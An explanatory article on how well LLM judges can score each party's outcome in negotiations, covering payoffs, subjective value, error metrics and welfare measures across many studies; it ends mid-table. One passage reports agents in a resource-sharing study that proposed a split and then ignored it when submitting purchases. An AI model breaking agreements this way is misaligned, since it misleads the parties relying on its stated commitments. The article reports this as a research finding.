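# Can a language model judge fairly assess how well off each party ended up?

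## What it means to score how well off each party ended up

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can both write text and grade it. Researchers call a model that grades text an LLM judge, or judge. Much of what judges grade has a single author, such as an answer to a question or a block of code. But a negotiation leaves two or more parties in different positions, and one grade for the whole conversation doesn't show who gained. So researchers also ask judges to score how well each party did. Researchers use these scores to rank negotiating agents and compare deals, and some train new agents to score higher.

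A party is any person, group or AI agent whose interests the outcome affects, including one that never speaks. The transcript is the written record that the judge reads. We can't tell whether a judge treats the parties fairly without knowing what a correct score would be, but negotiation researchers measure success in several ways that often give different results.

### A folding bike for $65

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a marketplace in which copies of its model Claude traded the belongings of 69 employees. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces one of the sales. The buyer's agent advertised for a bicycle of any kind, with a budget of up to $100. The seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some work, for around $75. The buyer's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and proposed $55. The seller's agent suggested $65, and the buyer's agent agreed.

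It is hard to tell how well each side did from those five messages, which may be all a judge sees. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which is typical of work that has a judge read dialogues, showed a Gemma model two negotiations in random order and asked which was more favourable to the buyer. A judge may also see private goals, such as the lowest price the seller named in an interview before the market opened.

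Some experiments use scoring tables. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) built games in which six parties settle five issues, and each party has a secret table that awards points for every option, up to 100 in total. There are 720 possible deals, and a judge that has the tables can work out a party's result from any of them by adding up its points on the five issues.

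The remaining possibility is the private reasoning of the agents in those games, who calculate and plan in a scratchpad that the other players cannot read. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) uses a language model to read such reasoning turn by turn and extract what each negotiator believed the other side wanted.

The judge's output also varies, and can be a number for each party, say from 0 to 100, or a choice between two transcripts. A choice like the Gemma model's gives no amount and leaves out the seller.

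### Four standards of truth

A party's payoff is its gain, computed from a fixed scoring table or from money received. The bike seller's payoff is $65 minus the lowest price the seller would have taken, and the buyer's is the highest price the buyer would have paid minus $65. Economists call these limits reservation prices. When talks fail, Abdelnabi and colleagues give each party the value of its best alternative to a deal, usually the threshold below which it would refuse.

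Which agents score higher can depend on whether failed negotiations are counted. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 120,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from 253 competition entrants. In negotiations that allowed trades across several issues, agents with warmer instructions earned more points overall because they reached deals more often, but they earned fewer points when only completed deals were counted.

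A payoff is exact, but it covers only what the table's author thought to include. Subjective value is how a party later reports feeling about the outcome, the process, the relationship and itself. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) developed the standard questionnaire for it, the Subjective Value Inventory, in *What do people value when they negotiate?* They asked 103 students, community members and practitioners what had mattered to them in past negotiations. Half never mentioned the tangible terms. Negotiation theorists then sorted the replies into groups, which led to a questionnaire with 16 questions in four parts. Each question uses a scale from 1 to 7.

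To test the inventory, Curhan and colleagues had 104 business students negotiate a sale of recycling equipment for points and then fill it in. The last column below gives the correlation between each part of the inventory and the points, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Part of the inventory | One of its four questions | Correlation with points |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the instrumental outcome | How satisfied are you with what the terms gave you? | 0.25 |
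| Feelings about the self | Did you lose face? | −0.06 |
| Feelings about the process | Did the other side listen to your concerns? | 0.16 |
| Feelings about the relationship | Did the negotiation make you trust the other side? | 0.05 |

Only the correlation of 0.25 differs reliably from zero, and even there, points account for about 6% of the variation in how people felt about their own result. Weeks later, the students chose teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grade. Their subjective value, but not their points, predicted whether they wanted the same counterpart again, which suggests the feelings are more than noise.

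AI agents can fill in the inventory too. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the agents' answers correlated with human negotiators' answers at 0.54, so an agent's reported satisfaction is at best a rough stand-in for a person's.

An outside rating is a score from a human who read the transcript but took no part in the negotiation. In *People prefer to negotiate with women*, raters each read five chats, imagined themselves as one of the negotiators, and answered 13 items adapted from the inventory. Outside ratings are cheap to collect and are the natural comparison for a judge. But the human rater usually sees only what the judge sees. When they agree, both may have read the situation well, or the same confident tone may have misled both.

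The last standard is what a party accepts when it has a choice. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. After a pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in confidence and drafted a replacement agreement, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, only one person did in nine pairs, and neither did in one. The drafts left the price unchanged in 73 cases and added terms on matters such as payment timing and transfer costs.

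A yes is good evidence that the party expected to be no worse off under the new deal, but it doesn't show how much the party gained or which of the two gained more. Satisfaction with the final agreement was also higher, at 5.64 out of 7 compared with 4.90 for pairs without the procedure, although Yang and Nyarko concede that some of this difference may come from the attention participants received in the interview.

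A party can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler (2002), in *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations*, found that negotiators who focused on their ideal price got better deals than those who focused on their minimum, but were less satisfied with them. Reminding them of their minimum afterwards made them more satisfied with the same deal by changing what they compared it with. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) scores its simulated price negotiations on both utility and a subjective measure because the two can differ in this way.

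In Anthropic's marketplace, by contrast, people got worse deals with no visible drop in satisfaction. In some runs, a weaker Claude model represented some of the staff. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. But on a fairness scale where 4 is the even midpoint, people rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once across the two mixed runs, 11 preferred the results they got from the weaker one. A sample of 28 is too small to rule out a real preference for the stronger model, but the fairness ratings don't reflect the price gap. If a judge gave lower scores to sellers with weaker agents, the scores would match their payoffs but not how they felt, so the judge would need to score the two separately.

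### What no reader can tell from the transcript

If the seller of the bike would have gone as low as $35 and the buyer as high as $70, then at $65 the seller gains $30 and the buyer $5. If their limits were instead $60 and $95, the same price gives the seller $5 and the buyer $30. The five messages could be word for word the same in both cases.

A judge that reads only the messages has the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for scoring them differently. The true difference between seller and buyer is +$25 in one case and −$25 in the other. Whatever difference the judge reports, its errors in the two cases add up to at least $50. If it calls the deal even, it is off by $25 each time. A more capable model would do no better, because the messages don't contain the fact that distinguishes the two cases.

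The same problem has been studied formally in reward learning, where a program tries to infer what an agent values from how it behaves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions (rules that assign a value to each result) often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. In the notation of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if the true reward function is R\* and the learner observes f(R\*), the learner may settle on any R for which f(R) = f(R\*). In the bike sale, the private preferences correspond to R\* and the transcript to f(R\*), so a judge that sees only the transcript can't distinguish between preferences that would have produced the same transcript.

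People with such different limits have good reason to write the same messages. Yang and Nyarko explain that bargaining theory predicts buyers will understate what they would pay and sellers will overstate what they need, since the other side could exploit the truth. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves an extreme version of this for a model of conflict: if every type of sender wants the same response and sending a message doesn't itself change the sender's payoff, the messages carry no information about the sender's type, and further rounds of talk don't help. Desperate and indifferent sellers both want a high price, so either might write "I can't go any lower."

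Real haggling does reveal something about each party's limits. An offer can bind the person who makes it, and refusing one risks the sale. The agreement at $65 suggests that the seller's limit was no higher than that and the buyer's no lower. Some questions also need no private information. In another run of the marketplace, with the weaker model selling, the same bike went to the same buyer for $38, which was clearly worse for the seller than $65. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* makes the corresponding point about rewards, that identifying the true one is often unnecessary when every candidate leads to the same result. So public talk can be enough to rank two prices for one seller, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the seller gained or whether the buyer gained more. When a deal covers several issues, public talk may not be enough even to rank the outcomes, because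 the ranking depends on how much each issue matters to the party.

The $38 sale also helps in estimating the seller's gain at $65. If the seller's agent was following its instructions, the seller's limit was $38 or less, so the gain was at least $27. Someone who read only the $65 conversation couldn't know that.

A judge that lacks the private facts will still produce a score, and it may do so by guessing from the kind of party involved. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked GPT-4 agents to guess the other parties' preferred options before anyone had spoken, and they got 61% right, against 42% for GPT-3.5. Both models are old now, and they were playing the game rather than judging it. Still, the result shows that a model can often guess preferences from stereotypes, since an environmental group probably does care about the environment. Such guesses should work best for typical parties and worst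 for unusual ones, so a judge that relies on them could be accurate on average but unfair to particular people.

### Measuring the judge's mistakes

Once there is a standard to compare with, the simplest measure is the level error, the judge's score for a party minus that party's true score. The gap error is the difference between two parties' level errors:

gap error = (judge's score for A − true score for A) − (judge's score for B − true score for B)

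A positive gap error means the judge favours A. If a judge scores every party 20 points too high, its level errors are large but its gap error is zero.

Published tests of judges tend to report other statistics, such as the Pearson correlation. It measures how closely the judge's scores and the true scores move together, based on how far each score is from its own average. Adding a constant to all the judge's scores raises their average by the same amount, so the correlation doesn't change. If a judge scored buyers correctly but always gave sellers 10 extra points, the correlation calculated for sellers alone would be the same as without the extra points.

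| | Seller, true | Seller, judged | Buyer, true and judged | True gap (seller − buyer) | Judged gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale 1 | 30 | 40 | 60 | −30 | −20 |
| Sale 2 | 45 | 55 | 50 | −5 | +5 |
| Sale 3 | 60 | 70 | 35 | +25 | +35 |

The judge's scores have a correlation of 1 with the truth among sellers and among buyers, yet the judge gets every gap between seller and buyer wrong by 10 and names the wrong winner in sale 2. Pooling all six scores gives a correlation of 0.91, which most people would accept, and the judged gaps have a correlation of 1 with the true gaps. The bias appears only when someone subtracts the true values from the judged ones.

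*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, warns that a uniformly strict judge's scores can correlate highly with human graders' scores and still be far from them. It therefore also reports the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the judge's errors. This measure shows how far off the scores are, but not whether the judge favours one side. The invented judge has a mean absolute error of 5, and so does a judge that favours neither side but gives every buyer and seller 5 points too many.

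Ordinary data handling can also hide a bias for sellers. Curhan and colleagues converted their students' points into standings relative to others in the same role, which makes sense for comparing students who played different sides. But doing the same to a judge's scores removes any bonus for sellers before anyone has checked for it. A role swap, which exchanges names, order or labels and leaves the outcome unchanged, can expose some biases of this sort even when nobody knows the true scores.

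When the judge gives a verdict instead of a number, such as which party did better, the usual measure is agreement. Some agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. The invented judge names the right winner in two of three sales. Chance agreement is 4/9, so the judge's kappa is 0.4.

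Correcting for chance agreement can lower a judge's score considerably. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers to compare in pairs, and found that "85% agreement" corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the reference labels 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.511. These two figures imply chance agreement of about 69%. The paper attributes the gap between agreement and kappa to a balanced spread of labels, but three labels used equally often would match by chance only a third of the time, so a lopsided spread seems the more probable cause.

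In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. The study is not about negotiation, but it shows that a judge can do well on one statistic and still fail a test based on another. Kappa also does not show which side a judge's mistakes favour.

### From separate scores to one verdict

Anyone choosing between deals must combine the parties' scores somehow. The utilitarian sum adds them. Another method, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the worst-off party's score. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains over a baseline, normally what each would have without a deal, so it rises with the total gain and falls when the split is uneven.

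When two parties negotiate only over price, the sum of their gains doesn't help compare deals. If the bike's seller would accept as little as $35 and the buyer would pay up to $70, their gains add up to $35 at every price in between. The Nash product and the worst-off party's score are both highest at $52.50.

Elsewhere the three measures often agree. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 1,535 two-player scenarios, taking each player's lowest possible payoff as the Nash baseline, and all three picked the same best outcome in 90% of the scenarios. The exceptions all came from one game, Chicken, in which each side hopes the other will back down. The payoffs were given in those scenarios, but when a judge estimates them, its errors can make the three measures disagree or reverse their rankings of the outcomes.

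Suppose a judge scores two deals between parties A and B, who both have a baseline of zero. Deal 1 is actually worth 30 to A and 70 to B, and deal 2 is worth 48 to each. The judge scores deal 2 correctly but scores deal 1 as 50 for A and 75 for B.

| | Deal 1, true | Deal 2, true | Deal 1, judged | Deal 2, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 30 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| Party B | 70 | 48 | 75 | 48 |
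| Utilitarian sum | 100 | 96 | 125 | 96 |
| Nash product | 2,100 | 2,304 | 3,750 | 2,304 |
| Worst-off party | 30 | 48 | 50 | 48 |

The Nash product and the worst-off party's score both favour deal 2 on the true figures but deal 1 on the judge's figures. The sum favours deal 1 on both sets of figures. In deal 1 the level errors are +20 for A and +5 for B, which gives a gap error of 15 in A's favour. Overstating A's score in this way is bad for A, because it makes the deal that treats A badly look acceptable.

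A much smaller error than this can make the Nash product select the wrong deal. An error in one party's score is multiplied by the other party's score, so a mistake about the poorer party changes the product most. With B scored correctly at 70, overrating A by three points is enough, since 33 times 70 is 2,310. The worst-off party's score still selects the right deal unless the judge overrates A by more than 18 points. The sum depends only on the total of the two errors, and would switch to deal 2 if the judge underrated deal 1 by more than four points in total. If the judge scores A ten points too high and B ten too low, the sum is still 100, but the Nash product rises to 2,400 and selects the wrong deal. A team that checked its judge only against total welfare would miss these errors.

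## Tests against payoffs that are known exactly

In the example above, overrating one party by three points changed which deal the Nash product selected. The size of judges' errors in practice is easiest to measure in games with fixed scoring rules, because the experimenter can compare the judge's scores with the exact payoffs. If the experimenter has recorded the deal correctly, any discrepancy is the judge's error, whereas when a judge disagrees with a human rater, either could be wrong.

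When the parties bargain only over a price, one formula gives the true gap between them. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, writes p for the price, and v_B and v_S for the buyer's and the seller's reservation prices:

seller's payoff − buyer's payoff = 2p − v_B − v_S

A judge can misread what the parties agreed, such as the price (a reading error), or misjudge what the agreement was worth to one of them, which in this formula means getting v_B or v_S wrong (a valuation error). If it reads the price as $1 too high, it overestimates the seller's payoff by $1 and underestimates the buyer's by $1, so the gap error is $2. Getting one party's value wrong by $1 changes the gap by only $1. But the price usually appears in the transcript and the private values usually don't, so valuation errors are likely to be larger.

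### Dividing food, water and firewood

*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models understand negotiations between people. It used four collections of dialogues: 119 trades of artefacts, 6,251 divisions of books, hats and balls, 1,030 negotiations between neighbours at a campsite, and 2,639 job negotiations between a recruiter and a worker. The players had private values for the things at stake. The researchers built 35 tasks from these dialogues, with up to 200 examples each, and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four smaller open models. All six models are old, but the study is useful because it tests reading and valuing separately.

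In one campsite dialogue, two neighbours divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. The model takes the place of one of them, for whom a package of food is worth 3 points, water 5 and firewood 4. This camper ends up with one package of food, two of water and two of firewood, worth 3 + 10 + 8 = 21 points. In one task, the model has to say how many packages of each kind it got, and in another, how many points it scored.

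GPT-4 averaged 65.3% on these end-of-dialogue tasks, the best result of any model in the study. But the average combines very different results:

| GPT-4's accuracy | Campsite | Books, hats and balls |
|---|---|---|
| What did you get? | 91.6% | 94.9% |
| How many points did you score? | 8.3% | 66.4% |

On the campsite points, GPT-4 did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer, which would be right 14.2% of the time. Yet the prompt listed the point values, and GPT-4 could usually identify which items it had. The prompt also required a single number with no other text, which left no room to work out the sum. When Kwon and colleagues let GPT-4 reason step by step, its accuracy on the arithmetic tasks they tried rose to nearly 100%.

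With room to reason, GPT-4 must also have read nearly all of those deals correctly, because a total is rarely right if the item counts are wrong. The original failure came from the format of the question. Anyone who asks a judge for only a score from 0 to 100 risks the same failure, although newer models that reason before answering should be less prone to it.

GPT-4 sometimes got the values wrong even when they were in the prompt. It identified its own lowest priority in every campsite example when the prompt contained no dialogue, but in only 75% when the prompt included part of the conversation. Kwon and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to recent text. A judge that reads two scoring tables and then a long transcript could make similar mistakes, or confuse one party's values with the other's.

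In the points tasks, the model saw only one player's values in each deal and reported that player's points. Its near-perfect arithmetic is evidence that its errors in the level of one party's payoff are small, but it doesn't show whether a judge would favour either party when scoring both.

GPT-4 did much worse at judging how satisfied the players were with the outcome, which they had rated on a five-point scale. Its estimates for the player whose values it could see had a correlation of 0.304 with that player's own ratings. It chose the exact rating in 41.7% of cases, while always choosing the most common rating would have been right in half. It sometimes classified satisfied players as dissatisfied, or the reverse.

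Access to a player's point values doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.36, for the other player, whose values it could not see. This fits the weak link that Curhan and colleagues found between people's points and their satisfaction. A judge that calculated every payoff perfectly and reported it as satisfaction might do no better than GPT-4.

### Small errors in the same direction

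Measuring payoffs in money removes most of the difficulty of valuing them. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,049 games between 15 AI agents. In each game, a requester tries to raise money for a cause from a holder, who starts with $100 and is told to keep as much as possible. The requester's payoff is the amount the holder gives away, and the holder's payoff is the rest.

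But the agents write in ordinary language, so Grok 4.1 Fast acted as a judge and read how much the holder had promised. It saw one reply at a time, without the rest of the conversation, and recorded any explicit dollar amount, or zero if the reply was ambiguous. It read each reply twice, and a third reading settled any disagreement. The first two readings matched on 98.4% of 8,882 turns, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was right.

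Two people labelled 300 turns to check its accuracy. Sadab and colleagues drew 60 of the turns at random and chose most of the others because they looked difficult.

| | Judge compared with humans | The two humans compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, 60 random turns | $0.22 | $0.10 |
| Exact match, 60 random turns | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Mean error, all 300 turns | $2.41 | $0.44 |
| Exact match, all 300 turns | 74.0% | 95.0% |

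On ordinary turns the judge was almost as accurate as a person. It gave the exact amount 95% of the time, so it got about three amounts in 60 wrong. Its mean error of $0.22 adds up to about $13 over those 60, so the wrong amounts were off by a little over $4 on average. On the harder turns, people still agreed with each other, but the judge often disagreed with them.

The judge's errors on the random turns all ran in the same direction, which matters more than their size because averaging over more games doesn't reduce them. Sadab and colleagues estimate that they add up to $1.76 over a game, and the average stays off by that amount however many games are included. If errors of the same size were as likely to be too high as too low, they would mostly cancel, and the average over 100 games would typically be off by about $0.30.

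The direction of the error also matters, because counting too much as a gift favours requesters in general and counting too little favours holders. A dollar wrongly counted as a gift raises the requester's score and lowers the holder's, so a $1.76 error in the amount becomes an error of about $3.52 in the gap between them. The validation doesn't report whether the judge counted too much or too little.

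These errors hardly affect the study's main conclusions, because holders' results ranged from giving away almost nothing to giving away most of the money. On randomly drawn turns, judging error accounts for only 0.7% of the variation in outcomes. The errors matter more when holders' results are close. The three most successful holders gave away an average of $0.00, $0.30 and $1.90, and those differences are about the size of the judge's error or smaller. The holder that averaged $0.00 was Grok 4.1 Fast, which was also the judge.

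In the 300-turn sample, the judge's error differed between holders, so it could change their ranking in a way that an equal bias would not. Part of the reason may be that some agents state their commitments less plainly than others, but the sample also included extra turns from one holder, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations. If plain speech does matter, two holders who give away the same amount could receive different scores because of how they write.

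The judge was much less reliable when it had to name the type of transaction. Its labels agreed with a human's at a kappa of 0.249, while the two humans agreed with each other at 0.864. In over half of the turns that the judge called a donation and the human didn't, the judge recorded an amount of $0, so it had treated an intention to give as a gift. Sadab and colleagues used only the dollar amounts, which was the safer choice. A broader question, such as which party came out ahead, would give a judge more opportunity to make this kind of mistake.

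### When the record of the deal is wrong

A judge can also read every word correctly and still get the payoffs wrong, because the parties may not do what they agreed. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash shared a pool of resources. Each agent sent up to five messages and then privately submitted its purchases. If they asked for more than the pool held, both got zero.

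This happened in 15.7% of 2,880 rounds. A judge model that labelled the records found a broken agreement in 41.7% of the failed rounds, or about 6.5% of all rounds. The 6.5% is approximate because the judge's labels agreed only moderately with people's. Some agents proposed a split and then ignored it when they submitted their own purchases. Someone who read only the conversation would credit both parties with the points from the agreed split, although neither got any. If that split was worth 50 points to one agent and 30 to the other, the reader would also report a 20-point gap that didn't exist.

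Simple software can make the opposite mistake. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) used a keyword program to decide whether negotiations had succeeded. In a check of 30 conversations, the program counted three as failures, but two of them were real agreements. In one, the agents had settled on 60 units of A and 40 of B without writing the required word, "ACCEPT". In a game where failure earns nothing, missing an agreement like this sets both parties' recorded gains to zero. The conversation log also left out each trial's costs and valuations, so a reader could recover the split of 60 and 40 but not what it was worth to either side.

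Tests of a judge against computed payoffs also need to check the program that computes them, because it can contain an error that affects one party. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran the six-party games of Abdelnabi and colleagues. They found that the original scoring program reduced the lead party's minimum by 10 points, so some deals counted as acceptable to that party when they weren't. If the lead party failed to make a valid final proposal, the program also treated its last valid proposal as final. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues corrected these problems and calculated total, worst-off and Nash welfare directly from the scoring tables, without a judge.

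### Asking only about the buyer

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, the Gemma judge compared negotiations only from the buyer's side. The dialogues came from AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets that include monopolies, deceptive traders and payment by instalments. The study tested a prompt that tells the buyer's model to estimate the seller's cost and aim for a high score on a formula. It compared this prompt with two existing methods. ReAct has the model reason before it acts, and OG-Narrator raises the buyer's offers on a fixed schedule from 50% to 100% of the budget.

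The judge preferred the new prompt to OG-Narrator in about 85% of comparisons, and to ReAct in roughly 70% to 83%. The study also computed a score for the buyer:

buyer's score = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Consumer surplus is the share of the available gain that the buyer captures. Negotiation power is how far the price falls from the seller's opening offer towards the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio measures how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. The researchers weighted these three measures to fit human preferences between pairs of dialogues, so the combined score is not strictly a payoff. For example, suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the seller's opening price is $550, and the buyer's budget is $500. A buyer who spends the whole $500 gains nothing in money but scores about 1.40, while a failed negotiation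 scores zero.

For the pair of models whose dialogues the judge read, GPT-4o buying from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average scores were:

| Method | One product | Several products |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.127 | 1.045 |
| OG-Narrator | 1.094 | 1.478 |
| New prompt | 1.662 | 1.563 |

The judge and the formula both put the new prompt first, but they differ on which alternative it beats by more. Its formula score, averaged over the two columns, is 0.53 higher than ReAct's and 0.33 higher than OG-Narrator's, yet the judge preferred it more often over OG-Narrator than over ReAct. This may be because OG-Narrator often failed to reach a deal. Across the five buyers tested against Gemini 1.5 Pro, it succeeded in only 42.6% of single-product negotiations. A judge comparing a sale with a failure will usually choose the sale, however small the buyer's gain. The study compares averages and doesn't match the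 judge's choices with the scores of individual dialogues, so the judge's error rate is unknown.

The study's sample prompt for the judge shows another weakness. Both dialogues in it end with a camera selling for $450. With the $400 cost and $500 budget above, the buyer's score is about 2.20 in both, so the right answer is a tie. But the judge must pick one based on something other than the result, such as the order of the dialogues or their tone.

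The same prompt includes the seller's private thoughts, which show that the seller would take anything above $400. That is enough to calculate the seller's profit of $50, but the question is only about the buyer. An answer in the buyer's favour doesn't show whether the seller also benefited. The sale probably helped both sides if the alternative was no deal, but the buyer gained at the seller's expense if the alternative was a sale at a higher price.

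The second case occurred when Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought from DeepSeek V3.2. Changing from ReAct to the new prompt raised the buyer's average profit from $6.10 to $19.60. The average price fell from $295.00 to $281.50, and 99.8% of negotiations ended in a deal with both methods, so the seller lost the full $13.50 that the buyer gained. The study's stated focus is buyers, but anyone who used its judge to measure how well both parties did would miss this loss.

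### Working out what each party wanted

A judge without the scoring tables must infer each party's values from the conversation. In Kwon and colleagues' campsite dialogues, GPT-4 correctly named the other player's top priority 79.2% of the time and lowest priority 69.2%. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

The job negotiations were harder. GPT-3.5 identified 78.2% of the agreed terms correctly, but it named the recruiter's top priority in only 19.3% of cases, which is no better than guessing among the five issues.

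The closest recent test uses the campsite dialogues again. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) reports that a prompted model with 70 billion parameters correctly identified the other player's top priority 63.0% of the time and the full order of priorities 37.3% of the time. Random guessing would give 33% and 17%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task did better, so a larger model isn't automatically better. These figures include predictions made early in the dialogue, which makes them hard to compare with GPT-4's, and they don't show how well the best current models would do.

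How much a wrong guess matters depends on the scoring table. In the campsite example, the other camper received two packages of food, one of water and one of firewood. If the three kinds are worth 3, 4 and 5 points in some order, the payoff is 15, 16 or 17. The conversation suggests that this camper valued food most, which would make it 17, so the worst guess would be two points off. The range is wider for a camper with three packages of food and one of firewood, who could have anywhere from 13 to 19 points. Valuation errors have a limited effect in games where the values are this similar. A judge that does well on these games could still be far off when one issue is worth nothing to a party or when the parties' price limits are secret.

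Inferring preferences may also be easier for one role than for the other. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found that negotiating agents could infer some of their partner's preferences from conversation alone. When the agents were given those preferences at the start, their accuracy passed about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, but sellers became accurate more slowly than buyers. These agents were negotiating rather than judging, but a judge that understood one role better than the other could systematically favour one of them.

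*TERMS-Bench* (2026) offers a way to measure such mistakes. It has a negotiating agent estimate the other side's price limit, urgency and stance, then averages the errors. Researchers could have a judge make the same estimates for both parties. None of the studies here has a judge work out both parties' payoffs from the conversation alone when each party has private values, so none directly measures the gap error in that situation.

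A party's offers can help reveal its preferences. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) combines the offers in a multi-party negotiation with what the parties say about their preferences. This worked better than asking a language model to infer the preferences directly, but the method assumes that the parties are sincere.

A judge that takes bluffs at face value will underrate the party that bluffs more. Suppose the seller of the folding bike would accept $35 and the buyer would pay $70, but the seller claims a minimum of $60 and the buyer claims a maximum of $65. At a price of $65, the seller really gains $30 and the buyer $5, but the judge scores these gains as $5 and $0. It underrates the seller by $25 and the buyer by $5, so the gap error is $20 in the buyer's favour. An even split of the real gains would require a price cut of $12.50, but the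 judge's scores would support a cut of only $2.50, which would leave the seller $20 ahead.

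## Tests against what the parties said and accepted

A scoring table can record that a seller got $65, but not that the seller felt insulted. The natural standard for subjective value is the party's own report, because everyone else has to guess at it from what the party says and does.

Even participants in a conversation can misjudge how much the other person enjoyed it. *Time is On My Side* (2025) studies fluent conversation between strangers, using 1,656 video chats whose participants later rated their enjoyment on a scale that went up to 9. In one chat, a speaker gave a 9 and believed the partner had enjoyed it too. The partner gave a 5 and complained that the speaker "didn't allow much of a two way street", so any single score for that chat would be wrong about at least one of them.

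Outside readers can't always tell a model's guess from what a person reported. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three expert coders read short texts and chose between the emotion the writer had disclosed and the one a language model had predicted. By majority vote, they chose the model's answer in 43.7% of cases and the writer's in 40.0%. The coders often disagreed, so the model's small lead means little. But a team that checked its judge this way would approve the judge's guess about as often as the writer's own answer.

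### What a party's report can get wrong

Self-reports also have faults. Someone who arrives in a bad mood may give everything low ratings, and a negotiator who gave away too much may claim to be satisfied to avoid embarrassment. People also don't know what other deals they could have reached. The camper in the previous section who scored 21 points could have scored 23 by swapping a package of food for one of the neighbour's packages of water. If the neighbour valued food most, the swap would have helped the neighbour too. A camper who never thought of the swap could honestly report being very satisfied.

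People may also use the scale differently. In *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues*, Chawla, Clever and colleagues (2021) found that women in those campsite negotiations reported more satisfaction than men, and older players more than younger ones. These groups may have been happier with their deals, or they may rate things more generously. The ratings alone can't show which, so it is hard to use them to compare two parties.

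A party's preferences can also shift during the talks. In Hale and Gratch (2026), *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, people playing a seller divided 100 points among four goals before a dispute and stated their preferences again afterwards. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58, although the players' bonus depended on the first. Some players may have discovered what they cared about, and others may have decided that the goals they failed to achieve had never mattered.

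Even a judge that read the transcript perfectly would not fully match the parties' reports, because the transcript doesn't show what mood a party arrived in or how that party uses a five-point scale.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Disputes are a good place to look for feelings in text. For *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) recruited people from more than 75 countries to act out a dispute between a buyer and a seller. The buyer is told that they ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew, and that the seller sent the wrong shirt and refuses a refund. The seller is told that they never advertised the shirt as a Kobe Bryant jersey. Each player also learns that the other has posted a damaging review. They argue by text chat over the refund, the two reviews and who should apologise, and either can walk away after eight messages.

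Before the chat, each player divides 100 points among the four goals. The payoff is then

payoff = sum over the goals of (points given to the goal × share of the goal achieved)

On average, buyers gave 57 points to the refund, 16 to removing the seller's review, 14 to keeping their own review up and 13 to an apology. If a buyer with these weights gets half the refund and an apology, and both reviews are removed, the payoff is 28.5 + 16 + 0 + 13 = 57.5. After the chat, the players answer eight questions from the Subjective Value Inventory. The corpus therefore has both an exact payoff and a report of subjective value for each party, which few dialogue collections do.

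*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,025 of these disputes. GPT-4o read each message along with the earlier ones and divided a weight of 1 among anger, joy, fear, sadness, surprise, compassion and neutral. For comparison, T5, an older model trained on emotions in Twitter posts, gave each message a single label without the earlier messages. When a buyer asked "But are you sure you will refund me completely?", T5 labelled the message joy and GPT-4o labelled it fear.

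The researchers averaged the weights over each dialogue and fitted a linear regression, a formula that predicts the parties' answers from the emotions. For the buyer's feelings about the relationship, it has the form

relationship score = b₀ + b₁ × anger + b₂ × compassion + …

and the fitting procedure picks the values of b that come closest to what buyers reported. Rakshit and colleagues fitted these formulas separately for each role and each of the inventory's four parts, on a subset of 406 disputes. The table gives the average R², the share of the variation in the answers that the formula accounts for.

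| Source of the emotion labels | Average R² |
|---|---|
| T5 | 11.2% |
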